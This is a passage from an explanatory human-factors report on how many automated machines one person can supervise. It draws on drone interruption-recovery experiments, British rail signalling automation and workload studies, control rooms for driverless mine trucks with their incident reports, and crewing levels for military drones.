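Relating a list of changes to the map also takes effort. Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, suspected that replay had done badly because St. John's version did not highlight events or let people jump to them. They built a timeline with a bookmark for each event and a small map that showed the situation at that moment. Nine students each supervised four simulated drones and left the room six times, for about two minutes each time.

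In one of Scott and colleagues' scenarios, a dangerous area moving south lay across a drone's route. On the current map, a detour on either side looked acceptable, but someone who had seen the area move would go north of it. Students with a timeline of earlier events noticed 90 percent of the events that had happened in their absence, compared with 75 percent for students without one. Recovery times did not differ significantly, and the timeline seemed to slow people down on simple problems because it included events irrelevant to the decision. Scott and colleagues also claim that students with the timeline made significantly better simple decisions, but the result (p = 0.102) narrowly misses even their lenient threshold of 0.1. With three students for each version of the display, none of these differences is firm.

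Better evidence came later from people who commanded a simulated drone team instead of supervising the drones directly. They recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with an interruption aid, according to the University of Waterloo's summary of the work, *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*.

Designers can also shorten a case by reducing what the person has to enter. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people without remote-control experience guide simulated automated cars through roadworks. One to four cars requested help at once, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. The cars steered along the path they were given and avoided collisions themselves. Participants drew the path with the mouse in one version, placed points along it in another, and chose among paths proposed by the car in the third.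 At the standard zoom, a car needed at least ten drawn paths, seven sets of points or three choices to get through.

Choosing a path was the least demanding, with an average workload rating of 6.1 on a 20-point scale, compared with 8.0 for placing points and 9.7 for drawing. Waits were also shortest when people chose among proposed paths, and the difference grew as more cars requested help. But a car can only propose paths if it can interpret the scene well enough to plan them, so this design helps least in the hardest cases.

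Workload also rose with the number of simultaneous requests, from a rating of 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four, and requests waited longer. One person who helps four cars in turn will keep some of them waiting even if she can switch instantly, so the longer waits alone are not evidence of a switching cost. The quality of the driving is better evidence. Each car's average deviation from the middle of the lane was 17 percent greater with two requests than with one, 34 percent greater with three, and 25 percent greater with four, so the decline was not steady. The participants were novices aged 18 to 28 who faced each combination only once, and the simulation had no transmission delay, so the study is more useful for comparing the designs than for estimating how many cars a trained assistant could help.

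### Long, quiet watching

A supervisor can also have too little to do. When people watch for rare signals, they tend to miss more of them the longer the watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This is a particular problem for supervisors who have to notice trouble themselves. As machines improve, failures become rarer, and the person has to stay alert for longer between them. St. John and colleagues' participants missed changes during busy 15-minute sessions, and staying alert through a night shift with one failure every few hours is harder.

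Even an alert supervisor can be slow to respond when automation fails if she has not been controlling the machine. Human-factors researchers call this being "out of the loop", and Endsley and Kiris studied it in a 1995 experiment. Mutzenich and colleagues cite that experiment, among others, in describing how automation leaves people less able to take over quickly. Someone steering a vehicle learns what it is doing from every correction she makes. A supervisor who only watches has to infer this, so after a failure she must diagnose the problem before she can fix it.

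These two problems call for different remedies. Breaks and shorter shifts can restore a tired supervisor's attention, and a software alert removes the need to notice that a machine has stopped, but in both cases the supervisor still has to work out the cause.

Supervisors are also poor judges of how well they can notice changes. In an earlier experiment by Smallman and St. John, participants greatly underestimated how hard it was to detect changes and how much a table of changes would help them. A manager who asks staff whether they could watch a few more machines may well get an overly optimistic answer.

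### Is 70 percent busy a real limit?

Later work gives some support to Cummings and Mitchell's 70 percent limit on utilisation. In a simulation of unmanned vehicles with 74 participants, vehicles waited longer for an operator's attention when the operator was busier, and a computer model that included this effect predicted performance more accurately. This is a good reason to keep utilisation down, but it does not show that performance drops at 70 percent in particular.

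In the queue calculation, the average wait rises smoothly with the number of machines, with no sudden break at 70 percent either. In *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review*, Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012) looked at 53 publications and concluded that supervising more vehicles generally raises workload and lowers situation awareness, while its effect on performance is inconsistent. Automation and display design change the result, so a single percentage is unlikely to suit every control room. As a planning rule, 70 percent is defensible mainly because it leaves time for requests that arrive close together.

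A supervisor's measured workload also depends on what counts as busy. Suppose the software records the minute she spends giving instructions but not the half minute she spends studying the cameras. With ten of the example machines, she is busy 65 percent of the time, but the recorded figure is only 43 percent. A manager might see plenty of room below the 70 percent limit and add machines, although an eleventh would already bring her to it. If cases took only the recorded minute, she could supervise 15.

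An average over a shift also hides the moments that cause accidents, because a supervisor can be idle for most of an hour and still have four requests at once. Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, therefore adapted fan-out to predict, moment by moment, when a supervisor was about to fail. Their participants supervised drones that were damaged when they crossed hazardous areas. The model combined the time left to deal with each threat and the supervisor's attention, measured by eye tracking. Two supervisors with the same number of drones could therefore get different predictions if only one had looked at the threatened drone.

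Breslow and colleagues first checked that the model also worked on variants of the task, then let it alert the supervisor when it predicted that she would fail to prevent damage. The alerts halved the rate of damage. Because the comparison was with supervisors who got no alerts, some of the benefit may have come from having any alert at all. A control room that already warns its staff about every approaching hazard might gain less.

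## How did railway signalling move from local boxes to regional control centres?

Experiments on supervising many machines usually last an hour or less, but British railways have been widening the area that one signaller controls since the 1950s. Signallers decide which train may go where and when. The trains still have drivers, but engineers automated the signallers' work one step at a time.

A signaller has to keep trains apart and get each one to its destination. The railway divides a line into sections, each with a signal at its entrance, and normally allows only one train into a section at a time. Movable rails called points switch trains from one track to another.

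### Levers, buttons and screens

*Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010) describes three generations of signalling equipment, all in use in Britain at the time. Balfe spent three years of her doctoral research at the headquarters of Network Rail, which owns and runs the country's rail infrastructure.

The oldest equipment is the lever frame, which dates from the 1800s. The signaller works in a box beside the line and pulls levers connected by wires to the signals and points. The wires only work over short distances, so the boxes had to be close together. Lincoln alone still had four in 2002. Signallers in neighbouring boxes used bell signals to pass trains to each other. Even lever frames included some automation, an interlocking mechanism that prevents a signaller from setting two conflicting routes.

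Entry-exit panels arrived in the 1950s. The signaller presses one button where a route begins and another where it ends, and machinery moves all the points and signals in between. Track circuits took over train detection. They pass an electric current through the rails, which a train's wheels short-circuit, so the panel can show which sections are occupied. Because the signaller no longer needed to pull wires or see the trains, the interlocking could stay beside the line while the panel was miles away, and one panel could replace several boxes.

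The electronic control centres of the 1980s replaced the panel with computer screens. They also introduced automatic route setting, software that uses the timetable to set routes without a command from the signaller. It was first used around 1989 at London's Liverpool Street, and 11 centres had it by 2010.

A signaller is responsible for an area rather than for particular trains, so the number of trains she supervises depends on how many pass through and how long each one stays. If 16 trains an hour each take ten minutes to cross the area, it contains between two and three trains on average. Adding enough plain track, which has no junctions, to double the crossing time would double that number without giving her any more routes to choose. Signallers told Balfe that they pay little attention to plain track and mostly watch the approaches to junctions and the exits from depots. Trains also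 get in each other's way, so a wrong decision at one junction can delay several of them. The fan-out formula does not allow for this.

### How many trains can one desk take?

Before a railway merges boxes, it has to estimate whether the remaining signallers could cope. Marshall and Murphy (2017), in *How Useful Are Cardboard Mock-Ups*, describe how they did this in 2002 for Lincoln, where the railway planned to replace three lever boxes, and possibly a fourth, with one panel. Because the new box did not exist yet, they took a busy quarter of an hour with six trains from a real day, and signalling managers moved paper trains over a drawing of the new track layout, minute by minute. This showed that two trains would conflict at 10:20 and that a freight train would need the same points two minutes later.

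The managers rated the workload on the Bedford scale, a ten-point scale developed in aviation, on which 1 means an insignificant workload and 10 means that the operator gives up the task. One signaller working alone would have a workload of 9, while two would each have a workload of 6 or 7, on the edge of what Marshall and Murphy considered acceptable. Three boxes with one signaller each would therefore become one box with two signallers during the day, so each person would cover the equivalent of only one and a half of the old boxes.

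The managers expected the workload rating for two signallers to drop to 4 if the panel also covered the fourth box, although this meant routing more trains and watching two more level crossings by camera. The signallers would see approaching trains earlier, could use a slow line to keep trains apart, and would spend less time coordinating with the other box. A wider area can therefore be easier to manage if it removes an awkward boundary. A later trial did not confirm that adding the fourth box reduced workload, but Marshall and Murphy still recommended including it for the flexibility.

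Failures were much harder. The managers rated the workload between 9 and 10 for most single faults, such as a broken crossing barrier or a failed set of points, and expected it to stay that high until someone fixed the fault, possibly for hours. Much of the extra work was communicating with drivers, staff on the track and repair contractors. The managers thought extra people in the box would not help, because the signaller has the overall picture and needs to control the response directly.

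For the second trial, Marshall and Murphy built a full-size cardboard panel and invented a busy hour with 18 train movements. Two managers acted as signallers while a third observed. The manager signalling the main Lincoln area rated the workload at 3 with three trains in 15 minutes, 5 with four trains, and 7 with five or six. Marshall and Murphy recommended a new assessment if the railway ever scheduled more than 16 trains an hour, or more than six in 15 minutes. They considered these limits very conservative because the participants did not know the timetable and the drawing of the track was the wrong way round.

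In one version of the trial, the second person only operated a level crossing. That person rated their workload at 1 or 2, while the colleague at the panel was at 7. The participants disliked this because they expected the crossing keeper to get bored. They preferred converting the crossing to camera control so that both signallers could share the work at the panel.

Level crossings also matter for safety. Marshall and Murphy analysed possible errors at the new panel and found that most would at worst delay trains, because the equipment fails safe. The exception was a signaller not noticing that a crossing was still occupied. Safety therefore depends on one person's attention more often at a desk with more crossings.

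Marshall and Murphy say that today they would start with the Operational Demand Evaluation Checklist, one of the workload tools that Pickup, Wilson and colleagues developed for railways. This spreadsheet covers the number and types of trains, the points, signals and level crossings, the line speeds, and disruptions. It sorts these into high, medium and low sources of workload, and a desk should ideally have roughly equal proportions of each. The checklist has separate versions for lever frames, panels and electronic centres. Because it needs only facts about the area, a railway can use it to compare proposed desks before building them.

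Another tool, the Integrated Workload Scale, measures how demanding the work feels to the signaller. Its nine points run from "not demanding" to "work too demanding", and signallers usually give a rating every minute while they work. A third tool, adapted from aviation, uses questions about time pressure instead of stress, because people in signalling can see stress as a weakness. Lowe and Pickup (2008), in *Network rail signaller's workload toolkit*, explain that no single method captures all the dimensions of workload. None of these tools gives a maximum number of trains per signaller, and someone still has to decide how high a rating is acceptable and for how long.

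### What signallers understood of the software

Automatic route setting downloads the timetable every day and sets a route ahead of each train as it enters the area. If two trains need the same piece of track, the software compares factors such as their priority and how late they are, and chooses the order that causes the least weighted delay. It repeats the calculation every ten seconds and acts on the result immediately. Since it does not plan ahead, it cannot reliably show the signaller what it will do next.

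Balfe interviewed eight signallers and two former signallers who had managed centres with this software, and studied older video interviews. Most interviewees liked the software, and one estimated that it did what it should 85 to 95 percent of the time. Some thought managers had their own reasons for introducing it. One signaller said it "allows management to give us a bigger area."

The software also changed what happens when the signaller does nothing. At a panel, a train stops at the next red signal unless the signaller sets a route for it, whereas automatic route setting keeps trains moving unless the signaller intervenes. One signaller called this "reverse thinking". The desk runs for longer without attention, but the software's mistakes also take effect unless someone stops them.

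Most signallers were willing to leave the desk for only two to five minutes. Balfe could not tell whether they distrusted the software or wanted to be nearby in case of an incident. Either way, the software can run trains for hours, but that is a poor guide to how long signallers will leave it unattended.

All the signallers knew that the software followed the timetable, but few could explain how it settled conflicts between trains. Their nine-week training course did not cover this, and signallers who transferred to an electronic centre learned to work the desks while the software was switched off. One described the software as "predictably unpredictable". Signallers could query why it was not setting a route, but they did not always understand the answer, and the software might have changed its decision by the time they read it.

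Signallers found ways to control the software without fully understanding it. They used reminders, which are markers that prevent anyone from setting a route past a signal. Reminders were meant to protect blocked track, but signallers placed them wherever they expected the software to make a bad choice. This kept the software useful, but signallers had to know where it was likely to choose badly and remember to act in time.

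The one signaller who found the software completely predictable worked with a simpler version. His centre had not had the money to program it for the junctions, so it followed the timetable and did not try to resolve conflicts. Even so, it had recently sent a train in a direction he did not expect. He thought this was a mistake until he checked the timetable and found that the train's route had changed. One interview is weak evidence that simpler automation is easier to supervise, but other research also suggests that understanding matters. In *Understanding is key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson observed experienced signallers at four centres for 90 minutes each. According to Balfe's thesis, signallers who often intervened rated the software's feedback and predictability, and their own understanding of it, differently from those who rarely did.

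Signallers trusted the interlocking completely. One said he trusted automatic route setting because "there's a net underneath". Every route the software sets must pass through the interlocking, so a bad decision can delay a train or send it the wrong way but should not cause a collision. This explains how people could work for years with software they did not fully understand. The interlocking does not catch every error, though. In one of the videos, a signaller described a train whose timetable would have taken it through a section that engineers had closed for work, which he called potentially dangerous.

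The software also created work for timetable planners. If they leave a code out of a train's timetable entry, the software does not recognize the train, and the signaller has to route it by hand. Planners could omit these codes for areas with older equipment because signallers filled the gaps themselves. One experienced planner told Balfe that the software had added a frustrating amount of work. A comparison of signallers per mile of track before and after automation would not count the planners' extra work, just as a robotaxi company's ratio of vehicles to remote staff does not count its field crews.

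Four of the people Balfe interviewed admitted that watching the software could be boring, and some signallers switched it off on quiet weekends to have something to do. Balfe found no suggestion that their vigilance declined over time, but interviews are a weak test of this because people do not know what they have missed.

### When the timetable breaks down

Signallers disagreed about whether the software helped during disruption. Some switched it off straight away, but others relied on it to run the rest of the area while they dealt with a problem at one end. The software could keep giving priority to a train that could not move, perhaps because it had broken down, and hold back every train whose route conflicted with it. It gave no warning of this, so several trains could stand still until the signaller worked out which one was causing the trouble.

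Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested the effect of disruption in a simulator. Six signallers with at least five years' experience at a large London signal box each worked through the same half hour three times. In one run, they set every route by hand. In another, they could set up fixed routes that the system repeated for every train arriving at the start of the route, and they had to cancel a route if a train needed to go elsewhere. In the third, they used full automatic route setting. The order varied between participants. Fifteen minutes into each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload on the nine-point scale every two minutes, and the simulator scored each run against the timetable.

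| How the signallers set routes | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Timetable score for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |
| Fixed routes that repeat | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Full automatic route setting | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |

Workload was lowest with full automatic route setting, and even after the platform closed it stayed below the level for manual work in normal conditions. But it also rose the most, more than doubling after the closure. Until then, the signallers had often been sitting back and watching. They then had to place reminders around the platform, work out what each train needed and route some trains by hand. Balfe and colleagues suggest that part of the increase was the mental effort of getting back into the task, which a signaller who sets every route herself doesn't need because she is already engaged in it.

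The three-point difference in score between full automation and the simpler fixed routes was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers did better with the fixed routes. Scores varied least under full automation, which seemed to help signallers who scored lower without it. The extra automation mainly reduced the workload, so if keeping to the timetable were the only goal, a railway could get most of the benefit from a much simpler system.

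The disruption was also milder than many real failures. The researchers limited communication because phone calls and radio messages could have hidden the effect of the automation. In the Lincoln study, communication was one of the main reasons workload rose so much when something failed, so the ratings after the platform closure are probably lower than they would be in a real incident. The scenario also lasted only half an hour, while delays on a real railway can build up over several hours.

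Every participant controlled the same area throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when managers use the lower workload to give a signaller more railway. If a manager extended a desk until an ordinary hour with automatic route setting was as demanding as an ordinary hour by hand, the signaller would already be at a workload rating of 4.4, instead of 1.8, when something failed. More trains would be affected, and the signaller would still need to catch up on what the software had been doing. Sizing desks by the workload of an ordinary hour would therefore use up the spare capacity that makes the software so helpful during disruption.

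### From 800 boxes to a dozen centres

When Network Rail took over the national network in 2002, it inherited roughly 800 signal boxes, which used a mixture of lever frames, panels and screens. Rail Engineer's *National operating strategy unveiled* dates some of the lever frames in Stockport to the 1880s. Global Railway Review counted around 500 Victorian boxes among the more than 800 signalling locations. Old equipment was becoming expensive to maintain, and the regulator was pressing the company to reduce costs and delays.

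Network Rail planned to move signalling into a few large Rail Operating Centres. The number of centres changed as the plan developed, from 15 in Balfe (2010) to 14 in Railnews' *4,000 jobs to go in Network Rail signalling revolution* (2011) and 12 in Network Rail Consulting's *Operating strategy*. Railnews reported that the programme would cost about £1.1 billion and take more than two decades. By 2030, 80 percent of the work should be finished, and annual savings should be at least £200 million. The signalling workforce would shrink by two-thirds, to 2,000.

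If a third as many signallers run the same network, each covers three times as much railway on average. Global Railway Review also reported that Network Rail expected passenger and freight demand to double over the next 30 years, so the number of trains per signaller could more than triple. These are averages for the whole workforce and do not show how much the track or traffic handled by any single desk would grow.

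The size of the area a centre controls is a poor guide to how much each signaller supervises. Railnews gave the example of a centre in Didcot that would control the Great Western network in England, from Penzance to Bristol and Paddington. But 2,000 signallers in 14 centres is about 140 per centre. If it takes four employees to staff one position around the clock, about 35 would be on duty at any time, each responsible for part of the area.

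Working together in one building changes the job. RailStaff described train company staff moving into the York centre to work beside Network Rail employees, partly to reduce the effect of disruption on passengers. Simon Whitehorn, then Network Rail's head of network operating strategy, called it "a big cultural shift" for people used to working alone in a remote box. Sharing a room with the train company could shorten some of the conversations that take up so much of a signaller's time during a failure, though it would not help with calls to drivers or repair crews.

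The centres opened one at a time. Rail Technology Magazine's *Rugby ROC opens to take over Stafford Area signalling* (2015) reported that a £22 million centre had opened in Rugby, one of six new buildings among the 12 planned centres. Opening a centre does not by itself close the old boxes. Before a lever box's work can move to a distant screen, engineers have to replace its wires with powered equipment and install automatic train detection. The pace therefore depends on how quickly the railway can pay for new equipment along the track, even where a signaller would have time for a larger area.

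Ten years after the 2011 announcement, Network Rail was still investing in lever-operated signalling. *Refurb of world's largest working mechanical signal box completes* (Bollen, 2021) reported that the box had just had its biggest refurbishment in more than a decade. *Network Rail improves efficiency but must manage the impact of fewer renewals*, an assessment of the year to March 2026 by the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reports that planned renewals in England and Wales have since been cut to 83 percent of their original level because of inflation. Its examples are track, tunnels and bridges, not signal boxes, but a smaller renewals budget makes it less likely that Network Rail will finish 80 percent of the move by 2030.

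## How many driverless trucks does one mine controller look after?

In open-pit mines with driverless haul trucks, a controller directs the fleet from a control room as the trucks carry ore and waste rock from the excavators to a crusher or a dump. In an interview published in 2020, a controller at a Western Australian mine put the average at 25 trucks per controller. A Chinese supplier's system supposedly lets one operator monitor about 100, but that figure is the system's capacity, not the staffing level at any particular mine.

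Mines first used driverless trucks commercially in 2008, in Chile and Australia. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) cites 1,070 trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. China has since overtaken Australia. According to the trade site Mining Technology, it had 2,090 driverless trucks in July 2025, up from 562 a year earlier, while Australia had 1,024.

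### Who does what

Mining companies increasingly direct their trucks from a distant city. By October 2015, Rio Tinto was running 69 driverless trucks at three iron ore mines from Perth, more than 1,200 kilometres away, according to ECD Online's *Rio Tinto deploys driverless trucks* (2015). Staff mapped each mine and put the map into a system that works out how the trucks should move. Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine now has one of the world's largest driverless fleets, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*.

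Mines had controllers before they had driverless trucks. For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) studied seven control rooms at four mining companies in Australia over six years and worked as a controller herself for five months. She describes controllers as allocating trucks and other equipment to carry out the day's plan. The controller gives these assignments to drivers in a crewed mine and to the software in a driverless one.

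Roads, dumps and loading areas move as the excavators dig, so someone has to keep the digital map up to date. This is a builder's job, though controllers sometimes do it themselves. When a truck stops and cannot restart, the control room may have to send someone in the pit to recover it.

Many other people still work in the pit, operating excavators, bulldozers, graders and the water carts that wet the roads. The controller relies on them for information. She cannot see that a road has become slippery, so one of them has to tell her before she can slow the trucks down.

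A Rio Tinto job advertisement describes a supervisor in Perth who leads up to 20 controllers across several mines and helps respond to exceptions. The advertisement is undated and does not include the number of trucks the team covers, so dividing the company's 305 trucks in July 2025 by 20, which gives about 15, would be of little use as an estimate of trucks per controller.

### Twenty-five trucks or a hundred

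The figure of 25 comes from Pascoe's thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), and is one controller's estimate of an average. That controller also mentioned having one builder. If the builder counts too, the control room has one person for every 12 or 13 trucks. The mine was probably BHP's Jimblebar, which *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) names as the source of the incident records that Pascoe analysed in a later paper.

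The same controller recalled that a crewed mine had 40 truck drivers who could think for themselves. The number of trucks per controller may therefore not have risen when the drivers left. But more of each truck's problems now reach the control room, because there is no driver to slow down on a wet road or look for a way around a blocked dump.

The saving in labour is still large. If each position staffed around the clock takes four employees, 25 crewed trucks need about 100 drivers, while one controller position and one builder position need eight people. This calculation leaves out the field staff, who now also recover stopped trucks. At one Chilean mine that switched to driverless trucks, the company interviewed more than 200 employees and moved 80 of them into the automated operation.

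Reuters' *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year* (2026) gives the higher figure, about 100 trucks per operator. CiDi sells driverless trucks and the software that directs them, and its chief executive, Albert Hu, said the ratio could rise further. The quarry that Reuters visited had 12 trucks at work. One operator there would supervise only those 12, even if the software allowed more, unless she also covered other sites.

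CiDi (2026) reports that it had shipped more than 1,900 mining trucks to nearly 40 mines by the end of June, an average of about 48 per mine. Pitts, writing for the trade publication Skillings, reports that seven sites have more than 100 trucks and the largest has more than 220. Most of the mines therefore have too few trucks to test the claim on their own. Pitts warns that these figures are the company's own totals of trucks shipped, not an audited count of trucks in operation.

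*Çin madenlere robot ordusu indiriyor* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, reports that CiDi's operator takes control only when the system signals for it. If so, she may have a narrower job than the Australian controller, who also plans the work of her 25 trucks. Someone else would then have to do the planning, and that person would not be counted in the ratio of trucks to operators.

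If a controller should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time, she has 42 minutes of working time in each hour. That is about 100 seconds per truck with 25 trucks, or 25 seconds per truck with 100. Radio calls, planning and paperwork have to fit into the same 42 minutes. She could manage 100 trucks only if most of them ran for hours without needing her and other people did much of the remaining work.

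In the newest fleets, the number of trucks per controller makes a difference of a dozen jobs per shift. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* lists 420 driverless trucks at Guanghui Energy's Baishihu coal mine in China. That fleet would need 17 controllers on duty at 25 trucks each, but only five at 100 each. The Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia had 100 electric trucks in 2025, according to Huawei (2025), and Mining Technology expects it to add 200 over three years.

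Reports on some other driverless fleets give the number of trucks but not the number of controllers, so they don't show how many trucks each controller looks after. AusIMM, the Australasian mining institute, reports that Suncor has deployed 91 driverless trucks, which haul all the ore at its Base oil sands operation in Canada. The Australian miner Fortescue has arranged to buy 360 between 2025 and 2030. The manufacturer SANY has deployed 60 at a copper mine in Tibet, about 5,400 metres above sea level, where thin air and severe weather make it hard to recruit operators, according to UA.News' *SANY deploys 60 autonomous electric dump trucks at a mine in Tibet*.

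### Why trucks allow a wider span than bulldozers

One person supervises far fewer of a mine's other automated machines. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe one workstation that controlled three drilling rigs and another from which one operator supervised bulldozers at a Queensland coal mine. Operators there started with two bulldozers and gradually worked up to four.

The bulldozers need more attention than the trucks. The operator assigns each one to a strip of ground and makes the first push by remote control. The bulldozer then repeats the push by itself, but the operator has to reconnect to it after at most 12 passes. Each bulldozer has four cameras, so three of them send 12 video feeds to the workstation. In 2019, a trainee was supervising three bulldozers at a mine in New South Wales when one collided with an excavator. A haul truck has the simpler task of following mapped roads between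 the same few places, and it can usually go much longer without attention.

The site also helps, because a mine has no public traffic and one company decides who may enter, where the roads go and what equipment every vehicle must carry. Crewed vehicles in the driverless zone have a screen showing where the trucks are and which way they are about to go. The company can also train everyone who works near the trucks, though staff at a new Australian coal mine told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the volume of this training had been their greatest challenge.

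Driverless trucks also travel fairly slowly. Investigators reported speeds of 40 to 47 kilometres an hour in two incidents. The trucks brake for obstacles by themselves and stop if they lose radio contact, so a controller who is busy with something else does not normally put anyone in danger.

Her delay does reduce production. Suppose a truck carries 240 tonnes and makes two trips an hour. The mine loses eight tonnes for each minute the truck stands still, or 40 tonnes in a five-minute wait. If the truck stops on a ramp and blocks ten others, the mine loses 440 tonnes in the same wait. A mine can accept such losses more easily than a city can accept a robotaxi blocking a junction, but they still give the company a reason to limit how many trucks each controller supervises. Twenty-five of these trucks move 12,000 tonnes an hour, so if slow answers keep them idle 1 percent of the time, the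 mine loses 120 tonnes an hour.

The safety record helps explain why companies are comfortable with this arrangement. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that the rate of haul truck incidents at Jimblebar fell by more than 90 percent over the four years that spanned the introduction of driverless trucks. The figure comes from *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), which analysed 998 safety incidents. A before-and-after comparison at one mine cannot separate the effect of the trucks from other changes in those years. Rio Tinto has reported a similar difference, with about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its crewed ones.

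### What still reaches the controller

Crewed vehicles cause many of the stops. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed the Western Australian regulator's summaries of 53 driverless truck incidents between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle entered the path reserved for a truck and made it brake, and in seven of those cases the two collided. The summaries cover only incidents that seemed serious enough to report. Routine stops, in which a pickup comes too close and the truck waits, are probably far more common, and they also take up the controller's time.

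Driverless trucks can also be a small part of a mine's traffic. CiDi supplied 56 to one mine where about 500 crewed trucks were working, according to a promotional release on ACN Newswire. Even if other dispatchers direct the crewed trucks, a controller responsible for the 56 would still have to deal with stops caused by crewed trucks.

Wet roads accounted for another ten of the 53 incidents. Trucks slid out of their lanes and, in two cases after rain, hit another driverless truck. One slid on a ramp that someone had overwatered, and an engineering analysis concluded that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues question whether emergency braking is the best response to a slide. A controller can prevent these incidents by slowing the fleet, but only if someone in the pit reports the wet road in time.

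Mismatches between the digital map and the ground are rarer but can be more dangerous. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision in 2014. The controller directed a truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know the truck would turn, and the truck could not stop in time. A controller with fewer trucks would have had more time to think but still would not have known the markings were missing.

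A truck that stops safely after a radio failure can still endanger the workers who go to recover it. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss in December 2019. A communications trailer failed, two trucks lost contact and stopped as designed, and two workers went to recover them. As the workers tried to board, both trucks drove forward.

The trucks had stopped in what the system calls exception mode, from which they can restart by themselves. People in the area followed instructions to deactivate their own vehicles in the system, which removed the protective zone around those vehicles, and the trucks resumed work. The workers had not noticed the lights showing which mode the trucks were in, and earlier network problems may have made them less wary. WorkSafe WA recommended robust networks, safe states that people in the field can recognize, and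 a risk assessment wherever staff can override safety controls. It also suggested that mines consider moving such trucks by remote control, which could add to the control room's work.

In February 2019, a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine reversed into a parked one after a wireless connection dropped and came back. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think a communications error played a part. The regulator, quoted in the trade magazine Fully Loaded, stressed that control room operators must be competent and that verifying local conditions is critical.

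The state also has a code of practice, WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, which describes the safety outcomes a mine should achieve. A mine may use another method that is at least as safe, but courts can treat the code as evidence of what was reasonably practicable.

### What the work is like

The controller who gave the figure of 25 trucks also called the work "relentless", and Chirgwin heard similar accounts in several control rooms. Some controllers had expected automation to make their work easier but found that their workload had increased. Part of the increase had little to do with trucks. Managers kept adding tasks, and every controller she interviewed had to report manually on the shift, although the fleet system already recorded large amounts of data.

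Communication adds to the load. Controllers answer the radio, the telephone and people who walk up to the desk, and callers cannot tell whether the controller is already dealing with someone else. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe an operator who received a second radio call while he was still using the software to act on the first, and had to ask the second caller to repeat the request. Requests for access to the site also interrupt building work, which needs sustained concentration.

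Chirgwin often saw controllers work past the end of a 12-hour shift, arriving before the production staff and leaving after them. Some worked six hours, and occasionally a whole shift, without a break because nobody could replace them. Sometimes a colleague or supervisor covered for them during a break. If two controllers had 25 trucks each, one would have 50 while covering for the other, so the number of trucks per controller can rise well above the control room's average during breaks.

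These findings come from interviews and observation, and Chirgwin acknowledges that her own experience as a controller could bias her. They do not show how much harder the job becomes with each added truck, and nobody in these control rooms rated their workload minute by minute as the railway signallers did. But several sources agree that controllers are overloaded, and the shortage of trained people makes the overload worse. Heavy workloads drive controllers out, which leaves more work for the rest and makes it harder to release anyone for training. A mine may therefore give each controller many trucks because it cannot find enough controllers, even if the trucks need more attention than those controllers can give.

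## How far have drones moved from a crew per aircraft to many aircraft per person?

Large military drones started out with more than one person per aircraft. Each US Air Force Predator, an armed surveillance drone, had a pilot who steered it and fired its weapons and a sensor operator who worked its camera. A mission intelligence coordinator handled much of the crew's communication with intelligence staff. The Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, also has a pilot and a sensor operator.

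In tests in 2005, single pilots each controlled four Predators at once, and in December 2023 a crew of two flew three Reapers for about half an hour. Neither arrangement became normal practice. Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico, describing plans for the Reaper, calls one crew per aircraft both the historical standard and the status quo.

### Why an aircraft with nobody on board needs so many people

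The longer a drone can fly, the more crew it needs. A fighter pilot lands with the aircraft, but a Predator can stay in the air through several crews' shifts, with each crew replacing the last mid-flight. Rob Perrin, an Air Force reservist who had volunteered to train as a Predator pilot, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a drone "demands more manning than a manned aircraft per sortie". According to the aviation reporter Stephen Trimble, quoted in The World (2015), the Air Force had few of these drones and needed them constantly, so it had to rotate crews around the clock.

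If each round-the-clock position takes four employees, keeping one drone in the air with a pilot, a sensor operator and a coordinator takes 12 people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The RPA Boom* (2010) reports that it could take as many as 170 people to launch, fly and maintain a drone and to process and distribute what it recorded. David Deptula, the general then in charge of Air Force intelligence, said the service had stopped calling the aircraft "unmanned" because there was "nothing unmanned about them".

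The number hardly fell over the next 13 years. In September 2023, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, Tony Bauernfeind, put it at more than 150 people for each Reaper orbit, which keeps one aircraft on continuous patrol. An orbit needs about four aircraft, three near the patrol area and one at home for training, so there are about 38 people for each aircraft the Air Force owns.

In *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018), another general, Steven Kwast, says that crewed aviation needs about 1.5 people per aircraft and that drones need far more. Because a fighter also needs mechanics and other ground staff, his 1.5 probably counts only the people who fly it and should not be compared with the 150.

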